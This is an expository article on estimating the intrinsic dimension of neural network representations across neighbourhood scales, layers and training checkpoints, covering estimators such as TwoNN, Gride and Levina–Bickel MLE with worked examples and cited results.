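# Intrinsic dimension across scales: how the geometry of neural network representations changes between layers and during training

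## What is intrinsic dimension, and why does it depend on scale?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a dataset is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the data without much loss. It is often far lower than the number of coordinates in which the data are recorded. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, but a set of photographs of one cup on a turntable varies only with the angle of the table, so its ID is one. Since the late 2010s, researchers have estimated the ID of the patterns that an artificial neural network computes at each stage of its processing, and they take rises and falls in the estimate as clues to what the network does with its inputs. The estimate depends on the scale at which the data are examined, so the same data can appear two-dimensional at one scale and one-dimensional at another.

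### From inputs to a point cloud

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and together they form a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. A vector of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, so running N images through the network and recording one layer's output for each gives N points, called a point cloud. Each layer produces its own cloud from the same images.

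The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of each point. The network's architecture fixes it, so it carries no information about the data. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) examined VGG-16, an image classifier whose ambient dimension climbs from 150,528 at the input to 802,816 at the first pooling layer and then drops to 4,096 near the output. At the fourth pooling layer, where each point has about 100,000 coordinates, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 19.

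A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token at every layer. Researchers must therefore also choose which vectors to use when measuring ID, and they commonly keep only the last token's vector. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final token's vector can hold information about the whole passage. The model also predicts the next token from this vector. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give both reasons in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They ran batches of 10,000 passages through five models. Each batch gave them 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions at each layer, and they found IDs on the order of ten.

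A cloud of all the token vectors from one prompt may behave differently from a cloud of last-token vectors from different prompts. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the average angle between last-token vectors from different prompts hardly changed with depth in the models they tested. They contrast this with earlier work showing that vectors from a single prompt point in increasingly similar directions at deeper layers.

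### The definition, and why no sample reaches it

Describing a position in a room takes three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is three. A position on a sheet of paper in that room can be described with only two, one along the sheet's length and one across its width. Two are still enough when the sheet is rolled up, even though all three room coordinates then vary from point to point on the paper.

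Mathematicians have several ways to make this exact, and for smooth surfaces the main ones agree, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, set out. The version that matters most here is the pointwise dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show that it is the target of the usual estimators, though they dispute that the estimates hit it in neural networks. It rests on how fast a ball around a point fills with data as the ball grows. Write μ for the probability distribution that generates the data, B(x, r) for the ball of radius r around the point x, and μ(B(x, r)) for the share of the data (the "mass") inside that ball. The pointwise dimension at x is

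d(x) = lim (r → 0) of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

On a flat sheet with evenly spread data, a ball of radius r cuts out a disc containing mass c·r², for some constant c. The ratio of log mass to log r is then 2 + log c / log r. As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity, so the second term goes to zero and the ratio approaches 2. The mass is proportional to r along a thread and to r³ in a solid block, so the ratio approaches 1 and 3 respectively. The density of the data changes only c, so it doesn't affect the limit. Curvature doesn't affect it either, because a small enough patch of a rolled sheet is nearly flat.

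We can't take this limit with a finite sample, because once the ball is smaller than the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, it contains only x. Taken literally, a finite set of points has dimension zero. Binnie and colleagues note that a single curve can also pass through any finite set of points if it can bend as sharply as needed, so every dataset would count as one-dimensional. They conclude that ID is a property of the underlying region the points come from, not of the dataset, which only provides evidence about that region. The most we can ask of an estimator is that it approach the right value as the sample grows. For some estimators, proving this requires neighbourhoods that contain more and more points but a shrinking fraction of the sample.

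In practice, every estimate therefore uses a neighbourhood of a particular size, and that size is its scale. The scale can be given as a distance, but it is usually given as k, the rank of the farthest neighbour used, counting outward from each point. D'Agnolo, Glioti and colleagues (2025) apply the same tools to particle collisions in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Collider Events and Model-Independent Searches in 100 Dimensions*. They find that in a sample of N points from a d-dimensional region, the k-th neighbour lies at roughly (k/N)^(1/d) times the distance to the farthest point.

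Because of this relation, even nearest neighbours are far apart in high dimensions unless there are very many points. With 10,000 points, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 1 percent of the distance to the farthest point on a two-dimensional sheet, and about 63 percent in a 20-dimensional cloud. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes four times as many points on the sheet and about a million times as many in the 20-dimensional cloud. For many of the clouds that networks produce, even the smallest scale available is therefore not small compared with the size of the cloud.

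### A noisy spiral

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, illustrates scale dependence with a curve in the plane. The curve has coordinates (t·cos 6t, t·sin 6t), where t runs from 0 to 1, so it winds outward through a little less than one full turn. Doimo scattered 20,000 points along it and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to both coordinates of each point. The result looks like a thin line about three units long, but under magnification it is a band a few thousandths of a unit wide. Along the curve, the points are on average about 0.00016 apart, a sixth of the noise's standard deviation.

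Doimo then estimated the ID over neighbourhoods of increasing size. When the average distance to a neighbour was below 0.001, the estimate was two, because a point has neighbours on every side at that range, as it would in the middle of a plane. When the distance was above about 0.01, or ten noise widths, the estimate was one, because the neighbours lie only ahead and behind. Between these distances, the estimate fell from two to one as the noise became small relative to the distance between neighbours.

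Both answers are correct. The noisy points fill a two-dimensional band, and the formal definition, which takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, gives two for any amount of noise. But someone interested in the spiral would prefer the answer one. D'Agnolo and colleagues face the same choice with data from particle detectors. The possible outcomes for two particles leaving a proton collision form a four-dimensional set, but the detector's limited precision in measuring momentum smears that set into six dimensions, so they sometimes avoid estimating dimension at the shortest distances.

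Larger neighbourhoods can also distort the estimate, because they take in more of the data's overall shape. D'Agnolo and colleagues show this with a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral in three-dimensional space, with successive windings 2π (about 6.3) apart. They measured the dimension of 10,000-point samples with two methods, which showed the same trend. At distances large enough to take in the whole roll, the estimated dimension falls towards zero, as if the roll were a single point. With one of the methods, it peaks at a distance of 6 to 7, where neighbouring windings blur together and the roll looks like a solid cylinder. The estimate settles at two, the dimension of the sheet, only well below that distance. When added noise gives the sheet some thickness, the estimate from nearest neighbours ends at three as the distance shrinks.

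The estimated dimension also depends on how one measures distance. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same rolled sheet as three-dimensional up close, where its thickness matters, and two-dimensional at large scale. Their large-scale estimate follows paths along the surface from neighbour to neighbour, so points on two windings that almost touch can still be far apart. D'Agnolo and colleagues measure straight across the gap, which makes those points close.

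Sample size also changes the scale at which dimension is measured. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced the TwoNN estimator, illustrates this with a flat plane that has slight noise in many extra directions. TwoNN uses only each point's first and second nearest neighbours. As more points are sampled from the same noisy plane, those neighbours get closer, noise accounts for more of the distance to them, and the estimate rises.

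### Linear dimension and parameter dimension

An older way to count directions is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the straight line along which a cloud varies most, then the line at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. Each line is called a component, and the variance along it is written λ. A researcher can then count how many components are needed to account for, say, 90 percent of the total variance. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², needs no such cut-off. It equals 2 if two directions share all the variance equally, and about 1.2 if the second has a tenth of the variance of the first.

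PCA and ID agree for a flat sheet but not for a rolled one, because a flat space must have at least three dimensions to contain the roll. *Neural population geometry* (2021) explains that PCA finds this containing space, whereas nonlinear methods can find the curved surface inside it. The two measures differ widely in trained networks. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to cover 90 percent of the variance, but estimated an ID of about 18. To rule out a fault in the estimator, they also ran it on artificial Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations. The resulting estimate was two orders of magnitude higher and kept growing with the sample size. The real network's low ID therefore reflects curved structure that variances and correlations cannot describe.

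The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, ran 80,000 images through several vision transformers and compared both measures on the attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. In the early layers, the number of principal components needed to explain 99 percent of the variance was close to the ID. In deeper layers, the nonlinear ID estimate peaked and then fell while the number of components kept rising, so PCA alone would have missed the decline.

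A curved surface of dimension d cannot fit into a flat space of fewer than d dimensions, so *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) predicts that the linear estimate of dimension will be at least as large as the ID. This is guaranteed only for the dimension of the flat space that contains the whole point cloud. The number of principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance can be lower than the ID when a few directions account for most of the variance, and so can the participation ratio.

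Research on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a new task, uses "intrinsic dimension" for a different quantity. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) is about a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The experimenter picks a random subspace of d dimensions, lets training move only within it, and repeats this with larger d until training succeeds. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension of the problem, which is 10 in the paper's toy example. Cheng and colleagues connect this line of work to LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a large model through small added matrices.

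That number measures how many degrees of freedom training needs. It is not computed from neighbourhoods in a cloud of representations, so it has no scale in the sense used here. However, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured value varies with the tolerated error and the optimisation method.

### Scale, depth and training time

For a fixed set of inputs, a researcher can vary the neighbourhood scale, the layer, and the point in training. Comparing points in training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Cheng and colleagues first varied the scale to find a range where the estimate was stable, then compared layers. For one model, Pythia, they repeated the layer comparison at successive checkpoints. Recanatesi and colleagues compared layers at a small and a large scale, before and after training.

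Expansion means that the estimated ID rises from one layer to the next, or from one checkpoint to a later one, at a stated scale, and compression means that it falls. Recanatesi and colleagues associate expansion with generating new features of the input and compression with selecting those that serve the task, but this is an interpretation of the measured change in ID. The ID can change while the ambient dimension stays fixed, for example at 4,096. The terms also do not refer to the volume that the cloud occupies. If a layer doubled every coordinate, the points would move apart but the estimated ID would stay the same, because the common estimators use only ratios of distances.

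Unequal stretching, however, can change the estimated ID. Suppose that 10,000 points cover a square sheet, and one side of the sheet then grows a million times longer while the other keeps its length. The gaps between points are now far larger than the sheet's width, so an estimate based on neighbours gives an ID of one, although the sheet is still two-dimensional. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses this example as a warning about networks. A layer that merely shrank the long side back would make the second direction detectable again, and the estimated ID would rise with depth even though the true dimension had not changed.

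## How is a curve of dimension against scale computed?

A scale curve gives the estimated intrinsic dimension of one point cloud at a series of neighbourhood sizes. To compute it, a researcher measures the distances between the points, then applies a formula at each size that turns those distances into a dimension. The preparation is much the same in every study, but the formulas and the ways of enlarging the neighbourhood differ.

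### From inputs to sorted distances

The researcher first picks a set of inputs and uses the same set for every layer and checkpoint, so that a change in the curve cannot come from a change in the data. The researcher then runs the network on each input and saves one vector per input, or per token, at each layer.

Researchers must also choose which vector to save from a layer. Each layer of a transformer computes updates and adds them to a running total, the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 language models. At each layer, they saved two vectors for the last token: the update from the layer's feed-forward part and the total after the layer had added that update. With depth, the ID of the update rose to a clear peak and then fell, while the ID of the total changed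 more gradually. For Image GPT, a transformer that generates pictures pixel by pixel, Doimo instead averaged the vectors of all positions to get one vector per picture.

The next step is to remove duplicates. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector of a passage's first token depends only on that token, so passages that start with the same token have the same vector at that position. The common estimators divide by the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is zero for a duplicated vector. *Less is More* (2025), which pools tokens from thousands of texts, deletes repeated vectors before measuring distances.

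The researcher then computes the distance, usually straight-line, between every pair of remaining points. A cloud of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs. Each point's distances are sorted from shortest to longest, and we write r₁ for the distance to its nearest neighbour, r₂ for the second nearest, and so on. Estimators that work with neighbours need only these sorted lists, not the coordinates.

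The curve has to be computed separately for every layer and checkpoint. Doimo's analysis of ResNet152, an image classifier, used 90,000 images and eight representations, from the raw pixels to the output, with up to 401,408 coordinates each. Using nine neighbourhood sizes per representation gives 72 estimates for a single trained network.

### TwoNN: one ratio per point

TwoNN needs only r₁ and r₂. Facco and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. They derive it by assuming that around each point, out to its second neighbour, the data points fall independently and with the same average density everywhere. Statisticians call this a homogeneous Poisson process.

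Suppose that the data around a point are d-dimensional. The ball that reaches out to the second neighbour contains one other point, the first neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it falls within a smaller ball of radius r₂/m is the ratio of the two volumes, or (1/m)^d. Whenever it does, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is greater than m, so

P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1

The ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's follows a Pareto distribution with exponent d. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for one point in four in two dimensions, and for about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The distribution doesn't depend on the density of the data, so crowded and sparse regions of the same dimension give the same distribution of ratios.

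The logarithm of a ratio that follows this law has an average value of 1/d. To estimate d, we can therefore average the logarithms over all N points and invert the result:

d̂ = N / Σ log μᵢ

If five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.20, the natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.0953, 0.2231, 0.0488, 0.3365 and 0.1823, which add up to 0.8860. Dividing five by 0.8860 gives an estimated ID of about 5.6.

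Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing N with N − 1 in the formula removes an upward bias. This change lowers the estimate here to 4.5, and the paper's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval for d of 1.8 to 11.6. With 10,000 points, the standard error would be about 1 percent of d if the ratios were independent. Nearby points share neighbours, so the ratios are not quite independent, but the paper cites earlier tests in which removing the shared neighbours hardly changed the estimate.

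Facco and colleagues originally estimated d from a graph. For each ratio μ, they computed the fraction F of all ratios that are no larger, then plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ. If the Pareto law holds, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope d. They left out the largest 10 percent of the ratios because a few outliers can change the slope. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10 percent. On a 14-dimensional cube, the same trimming changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91.

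The sum-of-logarithms formula is also sensitive to outliers. In a 20-dimensional cloud, the average logarithm is 0.05, so a single point with a ratio of 3 adds as much to the sum as 22 average points.

### Decimation: larger neighbourhoods from fewer points

TwoNN run on the whole point cloud estimates dimension at the smallest scale the sample allows, which gives one point on the scale curve. Facco and colleagues reach larger scales by thinning the cloud, or decimation. They split the data at random into subsets of equal size, run TwoNN on each subset and average the results, then repeat this with smaller subsets. Smaller subsets give estimates at larger scales because each point's nearest neighbours are farther away.

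Under the scaling rule of D'Agnolo and colleagues, halving a sample of dimension d multiplies the distance to a neighbour by 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. Eight halvings leave one point in 256 and make the distances 16 times as long in two dimensions, but only about a third longer in twenty. Even a long scale curve therefore covers a narrow range of distances when the cloud is high-dimensional.

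Small subsets also give imprecise estimates. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) show this in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, using 5,000 points on a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space, to which they added heavy noise. They compared decimated TwoNN with their own estimator, Gride, which keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours.

| Estimator | Points per estimate | Neighbours compared | Estimated ID | Confidence interval |
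|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.991 | 2.910 to 3.075 |
| TwoNN | 1,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.990 | 2.811 to 3.182 |
| TwoNN | 50 | 1st and 2nd | 3.541 | 2.682 to 4.681 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1st and 2nd | 1.706 | 0.692 to 4.368 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 2nd and 4th | 3.014 | 2.953 to 3.074 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 100th and 200th | 2.699 | 2.688 to 2.710 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 250th and 500th | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
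| Gride | 5,000 | 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

TwoNN's estimate came near one only when all but five points were discarded, and the interval then ran from below one to above four. Averaging over many subsets of the same size reduces this scatter, but it does not remove the bias of very small subsets. Denti and colleagues found such a bias at large scales when they repeatedly halved a noisy two-dimensional sample of 50,000 points, leaving as few as 12 points in some subsets.

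### Gride: more distant neighbours from all the points

For each point, Gride takes the ratio of the distances to two neighbours, usually with one rank twice the other. If the nearer one is the h-th nearest neighbour, the ratio is μ = r₂ₕ/rₕ, and the neighbourhood scale k is 2h. Setting h = 1 gives the TwoNN ratio, and larger values of h use more distant neighbours.

The ball that reaches the 2h-th neighbour holds twice as many points as the ball that reaches the h-th. At constant density, it should have about twice the volume, so in d dimensions its radius should be about 2^(1/d) times as large. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, whatever the value of h. Individual ratios scatter widely around this value when h is small and stay close to it when h is large, because a count of several hundred points varies less, in proportion, than a count of one or two.

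To get the exact distribution, Doimo divides the space around a point into shells, each bounded by successive neighbours. In a Poisson process, the volumes of these shells are independent and all follow the same exponential distribution. The inner ball, out to the h-th neighbour, consists of h such volumes, and so does the region between the h-th and the 2h-th neighbour. The volume of the outer region divided by that of the inner ball equals μ^d − 1. The density of the data cancels in this division, as it did for TwoNN, and the probability density of μ is

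p(μ | d) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(h−1) / [ B(h, h) · μ^((2h−1)d + 1) ], for μ > 1

Here B is the beta function, which only scales the expression so that the total probability is one. Setting h = 1 gives the Pareto density, d·μ^(−d−1).

The likelihood of a candidate value of d is the product of these densities over all N points, and Gride's estimate is the value of d that makes it largest. At the maximum, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero:

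N/d + (h − 1) · Σ [ μᵢ^d · log μᵢ / (μᵢ^d − 1) ] − (2h − 1) · Σ log μᵢ = 0

For h = 1, the middle term is zero and the equation reduces to the TwoNN formula. For larger h, no formula gives d directly, but the left side falls steadily from large positive values to negative ones as d grows, so it crosses zero once. Doimo finds the crossing by bisection. The search starts with the interval from 0.001 to 1,000. Each step checks the sign at the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Twenty steps narrow the interval to a width of about 0.001.

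The shape of the likelihood near its peak also gives a 95 percent confidence interval, d̂ ± 1.96/√I, where I is the negative of the second derivative of the log-likelihood at the estimate. A sharp peak gives a narrow interval. The interval accounts only for random scatter and assumes that the Poisson model is right, so it can be narrow and still miss the true dimension. In one of Doimo's tests on two-dimensional data, the estimate at h = 256 was 1.930 ± 0.001. In the spiral experiment, the interval ran from 1.557 to 1.562, although the true dimension is one. Doimo recommends comparing the observed distribution of ratios with the one the model predicts, which at least exposes the worst failures.

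Researchers trace the whole curve by doubling the neighbour ranks at each step: (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and so on. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) does this for the vectors that language models produce from image captions. Its 5,436 captions allowed 12 estimates at each layer. The last estimate uses the 2,048th and 4,096th neighbours. A ball that reaches the 4,096th neighbour contains three-quarters of the cloud, so this estimate is hardly local.

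Papers label these scales differently. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses k for the nearer rank, so k = 32 there means the pair (32, 64). For each model and checkpoint, it picks a k from a range where the estimate is stable. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to choose the neighbourhood size automatically.

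### Why higher ranks help with noise, and what they cost

Noise affects the estimate less when the estimator compares longer distances. Decimation and Gride both lengthen the distances, but Gride also makes the neighbourhoods more equal in size. In a decimated cloud, some points still have two neighbours within the range of the noise, and the ratios of the distances to them reflect the dimension of the noise. Gride mostly avoids this because a 64th neighbour is rarely that close.

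Doimo measured the effect on the noisy spiral in the plane by comparing how well one and two dimensions explained the observed ratios. With decimation, two dimensions were still more probable when the average neighbour distance was about four times the standard deviation of the noise, whereas with Gride, one dimension was already more probable at three times. In a similar test with 16,000 points on a noisy spiral in three-dimensional space, Gride's estimate had fallen to 1.006 at a scale where decimated TwoNN still gave 1.3 and the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 1.48.

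However, the density must now be roughly constant over a much larger ball. This requirement fails near the edges of the data, and in high dimensions most of the data lie near an edge. Doimo sampled 32,000 points evenly from cubes of known dimension. For the two-dimensional cube, Gride gave 1.97 with ranks (1, 2) and 1.98 with ranks (16, 32). For the 50-dimensional cube, it gave 34 with ranks (1, 2), already far too low, and 30 with ranks (16, 32). Denti and colleagues found that the estimates for evenly filled cubes fall towards one as the farther neighbour approaches the far end of the data.

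If the curve falls as the neighbourhood grows, noise may have stopped inflating the estimate, or the neighbourhood may have reached the edge of the data. The curve alone does not always show which.

### MLE: all the neighbours up to the k-th

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, start from the same Poisson model but use every distance out to the k-th neighbour. Their estimate at a point x is

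d̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log( rₖ / rⱼ ) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1

Gride also maximises a likelihood, but in this literature "MLE" almost always means the Levina–Bickel estimator. That estimator gives a separate value for each of the N points, so the researcher has to combine them into one, and the result depends on how they are averaged.

With k = 2, the sum has a single term and the pointwise estimate is 1/log μ. The five ratios from the TwoNN example then give 10.5, 4.5, 20.5, 3.0 and 5.5. Levina and Bickel averaged such values directly, which here would give 8.8. In a comment on their paper, MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out that the likelihood of all the points together calls for a harmonic mean, in which we average the inverses and then invert the result:

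d̂ = [ (1/N) · Σ 1/d̂ₖ(xᵢ) ]^(−1)

This gives 5.6, the same as TwoNN. The direct average is higher because a ratio close to 1, such as 1.05, produces a very large pointwise value, and such ratios are common by chance when k is small. The gap narrows as k grows. Both versions are still used (Joshi and colleagues list both), so two MLE curves may differ only because they use different averaging methods.

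Levina and Bickel also average their results over a range of k. A scale curve needs a separate value for each k, so the researcher has to leave out this second average.

For large neighbourhoods, Denti and colleagues prefer Gride to MLE. MLE uses all k distances around each point, so the neighbourhoods of nearby points overlap heavily and the distance ratios are far from independent. Gride uses two distances per point, which reduces the overlap. They tested the estimators on Gaussian clouds of 1,000 points in two and five dimensions, with noise added in five more. The noise inflated every estimate at small scales, but as the neighbourhoods grew, Gride's estimate fell faster than MLE's did with either kind of averaging.

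### Local TwoNN: an estimate for every token

TwoNN and Gride, as described so far, give one dimension estimate for the whole cloud at each scale, as if every part had the same dimension. *Less is More* adapts TwoNN to make local estimates for language models. Its three settings are the number of text sequences (M), the number of token vectors (N), and the size of the neighbourhood around each token (L).

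The procedure draws M sequences at random from a collection of texts and computes the vector of every token in them at the chosen layer. It then removes duplicates and draws N of the remaining vectors at random. For each of these, it finds the L nearest neighbours among the N vectors and runs TwoNN on that group alone. This gives N dimensions, one per token, and the paper usually reports their mean. In its main experiments, M was 7,000, N was 60,000 and L was 128. For a tiny transformer that learned modular addition, the paper used all the sequences, up to 3,000 tokens, and neighbourhoods of 64.

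L sets the size of the region from which TwoNN collects its ratios, but each ratio still compares a first and a second neighbour within that region. Increasing L therefore adds ratios from a wider area, whereas increasing Gride's k makes the compared distances longer.

The local estimates varied widely from token to token, which is a sign, according to the paper, that the cloud has different dimensions in different places. Some of the spread must be sampling error, because even 128 independent ratios leave an error of about 9 percent in each estimate. The mean over 60,000 tokens has much less sampling error.

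### Counting pairs, fitting flat patches and extrapolating

An older method uses the correlation integral C(r), the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. For d-dimensional data, C(r) grows in proportion to r^d, so the slope of log C(r) against log r gives the dimension. If doubling the radius quadruples the number of pairs, the dimension is two. Plotting the slope at each radius gives a curve of dimension against scale, with scale measured as a distance instead of a neighbour rank.

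Facco and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, if all 50 million pairs of points in a 10,000-point cloud in 20 dimensions lay within some distance of each other, only about 50 pairs would lie within half that distance, provided that the growth law held up to the larger distance.

Another family of methods applies PCA inside small balls, where a curved surface is nearly flat. Binnie and colleagues call such estimators tangential. Doimo describes one by Little and colleagues, which computes the variances along the principal components in balls of increasing radius. The variances along the surface grow with the ball, whereas those due to noise stay about the same. Once the ball is larger than the noise, a gap opens between the large variances and the rest, and the number of large variances is the ID. In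 a still larger ball, the surface curves noticeably and the gap becomes harder to see.

Recanatesi and colleagues also use balls of increasing radius, but compute the participation ratio in each one and look for a plateau. This avoids deciding where the gap is, and the result need not be a whole number. Both methods need many points in each ball, because ten points can show variation in at most nine directions, whatever the true dimension.

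GeoMLE, by Gomtsyan and colleagues, tries to correct the Levina–Bickel estimator for uneven density. According to Doimo, it draws 20 random subsets of the data and records the Levina–Bickel estimate and the average distance to the k-th neighbour for each. It then fits a quadratic curve to these pairs and extends it to a distance of zero, where the formal definition of dimension applies. This gives a single extrapolated value, but repeating the procedure on smaller samples produces a scale curve. GeoMLE was the least stable of six estimators in Doimo's tests. On recordings of spoken letters, its estimates of the ID ranged from 16 to 28 across scales, while the accepted range is 16 to 22.

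Doimo's comparison also included DANCo and ESS, which use the angles between neighbours. DANCo compares distances and angles with those in artificial samples of known dimension. ESS measures how close to perpendicular the directions to different neighbours are, since random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

Comparing estimators at the same nominal k can mislead, because each uses a different set of neighbours and perhaps a different number of points. Doimo instead plots each curve against N/k̄, the number of points divided by the average neighbour rank. For images of the handwritten digit 1, four methods gave similar IDs at an N/k̄ of about 700, although their samples ranged from 1,685 to 6,742 images.

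### Software and running time

Several free packages do these calculations. DADApy, a Python package from the group that developed TwoNN and Gride, includes both estimators, and Bavaresco and colleagues used it for their curves. The R package *intRinsic* (2021) has one function that runs TwoNN on decimated data and another that runs Gride over a sequence of ranks. Scikit-dimension, also for Python, includes many older estimators, among them MLE, DANCo, ESS and the correlation integral.

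Computing the distances between points takes most of the time. That time grows with the square of the number of points and in proportion to the ambient dimension, so twice as many points take four times as long. Once the distances are known, maximizing Gride's likelihood for 50,000 points takes 0.28 seconds. On 50,000 small colour images, Doimo timed Gride, TwoNN and MLE at about 2 minutes each for a single estimate on a 12-core processor. DANCo took 19 minutes, GeoMLE 26, and ESS 80.

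Denti and colleagues timed the estimators on the same image collection and found different ratios. DANCo took 6.7 times as long as Gride, GeoMLE 21 times, and ESS 1.4 times. The ESS ratio probably differs mostly because they ran ESS once on the whole dataset, whereas Doimo's version computed angles around every point.

Gride takes about half as long as decimated TwoNN to compute a full scale curve when the ambient dimension is large, because it computes all its scales from one set of sorted distances, while decimation has to find neighbours again in every subset. Each half of the data has a quarter of the pairs, so the two halves together add half of the time taken for the full cloud, the four quarters of the data add a quarter of that time, and the total approaches twice the time for the full cloud. Gride also needs little memory because it stores only the distances at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and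 so on. For ranks up to 512, that is ten numbers per point, whereas MLE would need all 512.

Even so, the computation adds up over a whole study. A model with 32 layers and 20 checkpoints has 640 point clouds, and each needs its own set of distances.

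## How should the rises, plateaus and falls of one curve be read?

Researchers usually look for a plateau in the scale curve, a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimated ID hardly changes, and take its height as the ID of the data. They attribute higher estimates at smaller scales to noise, and they expect curvature, uneven density and the edges of the data to distort estimates at larger scales. This method works well on low-dimensional artificial data, but many real datasets have no plateau, and in high dimensions a nearly flat curve can lie far below the true ID.

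### The plateau rule

Facco and colleagues proposed the rule for data in which a few directions matter much more than the rest. In one of their examples, a simulation of a molecule with N atoms, all 3N coordinates can vary, so an estimator with unlimited data should give 3N. But most of these movements are tiny because neighbouring atoms block each other. Facco and colleagues want to count only the "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves substantially. If the small movements have size σ, the count should be the same at a scale of 10σ as at 100σ, and they trust the count because of this stability.

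They tested the rule on 50,000 points from a flat plane, with slight noise in 20 other directions. Decimated TwoNN gave a plateau at two for subsets of around 1,000 points. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because of the noise, and the smallest gave estimates near one, since any two points lie on a line. For points on a Swiss roll, the plateau was at about 500 points with the weaker of two noise levels and about 100 with the stronger, because stronger noise requires larger neighbourhoods and therefore smaller subsets.

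Random error also shrinks as neighbourhoods grow. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of the Levina–Bickel estimate at a single point as about d²/(k − 3), where d is the intrinsic dimension (ID) and k is the number of neighbours. In ten dimensions, the standard error is therefore about 3.8 with 10 neighbours and 1 with 103. But larger neighbourhoods also introduce bias, which can raise or lower the estimate. Di Noia and colleagues note that curvature can make the ID look too large at large scales, as when a neighbourhood spans several windings of a Swiss roll and the roll looks solid, while edges lower it.

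### A common axis

Doimo can compare estimators on the axis N/k̄, the number of points divided by the mean neighbour rank, because the ball that reaches a point's k-th neighbour contains about k/N of the data. For a given distribution, this share determines the ball's radius, whatever the sample size. With 16,000 points and ranks (16, 32), Gride has a k̄ of 24, so N/k̄ is 667. TwoNN (k̄ = 1.5) reaches the same value with a subset of 1,000 points, and MLE with ten neighbours (k̄ = 5.5) reaches it with about 3,700.

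Neighbourhoods get smaller towards the right of a plot against N/k̄, so noise appears as a rise towards the right. The same N/k̄ can correspond to different distances in different point clouds. Under the scaling rule of D'Agnolo and colleagues, a ball that holds a thousandth of the data has a radius of about 3 percent of the distance to the farthest point in two dimensions, and 71 percent in twenty. Noise of a given width can therefore dominate the estimate for one layer and be negligible for another at the same N/k̄.

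### Noise in data of known dimension

Doimo ran six estimators on the noisy spiral in three-dimensional space. At the smallest scales, where the distance between neighbours was about the width of the noise, TwoNN and Gride estimated a dimension of almost three. At an N/k̄ of about 500, Gride's estimate had already fallen to 1.006, while the other five were still between 1.3 (TwoNN) and 1.48 (MLE). In larger neighbourhoods, Gride's estimate stayed at one, and most of the others gradually approached one.

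On a noisy two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the Gride curve had a plateau but the decimated TwoNN curve did not. A missing plateau can therefore be caused by the estimator, so a second estimator is worth trying before concluding that the data have no preferred scale.

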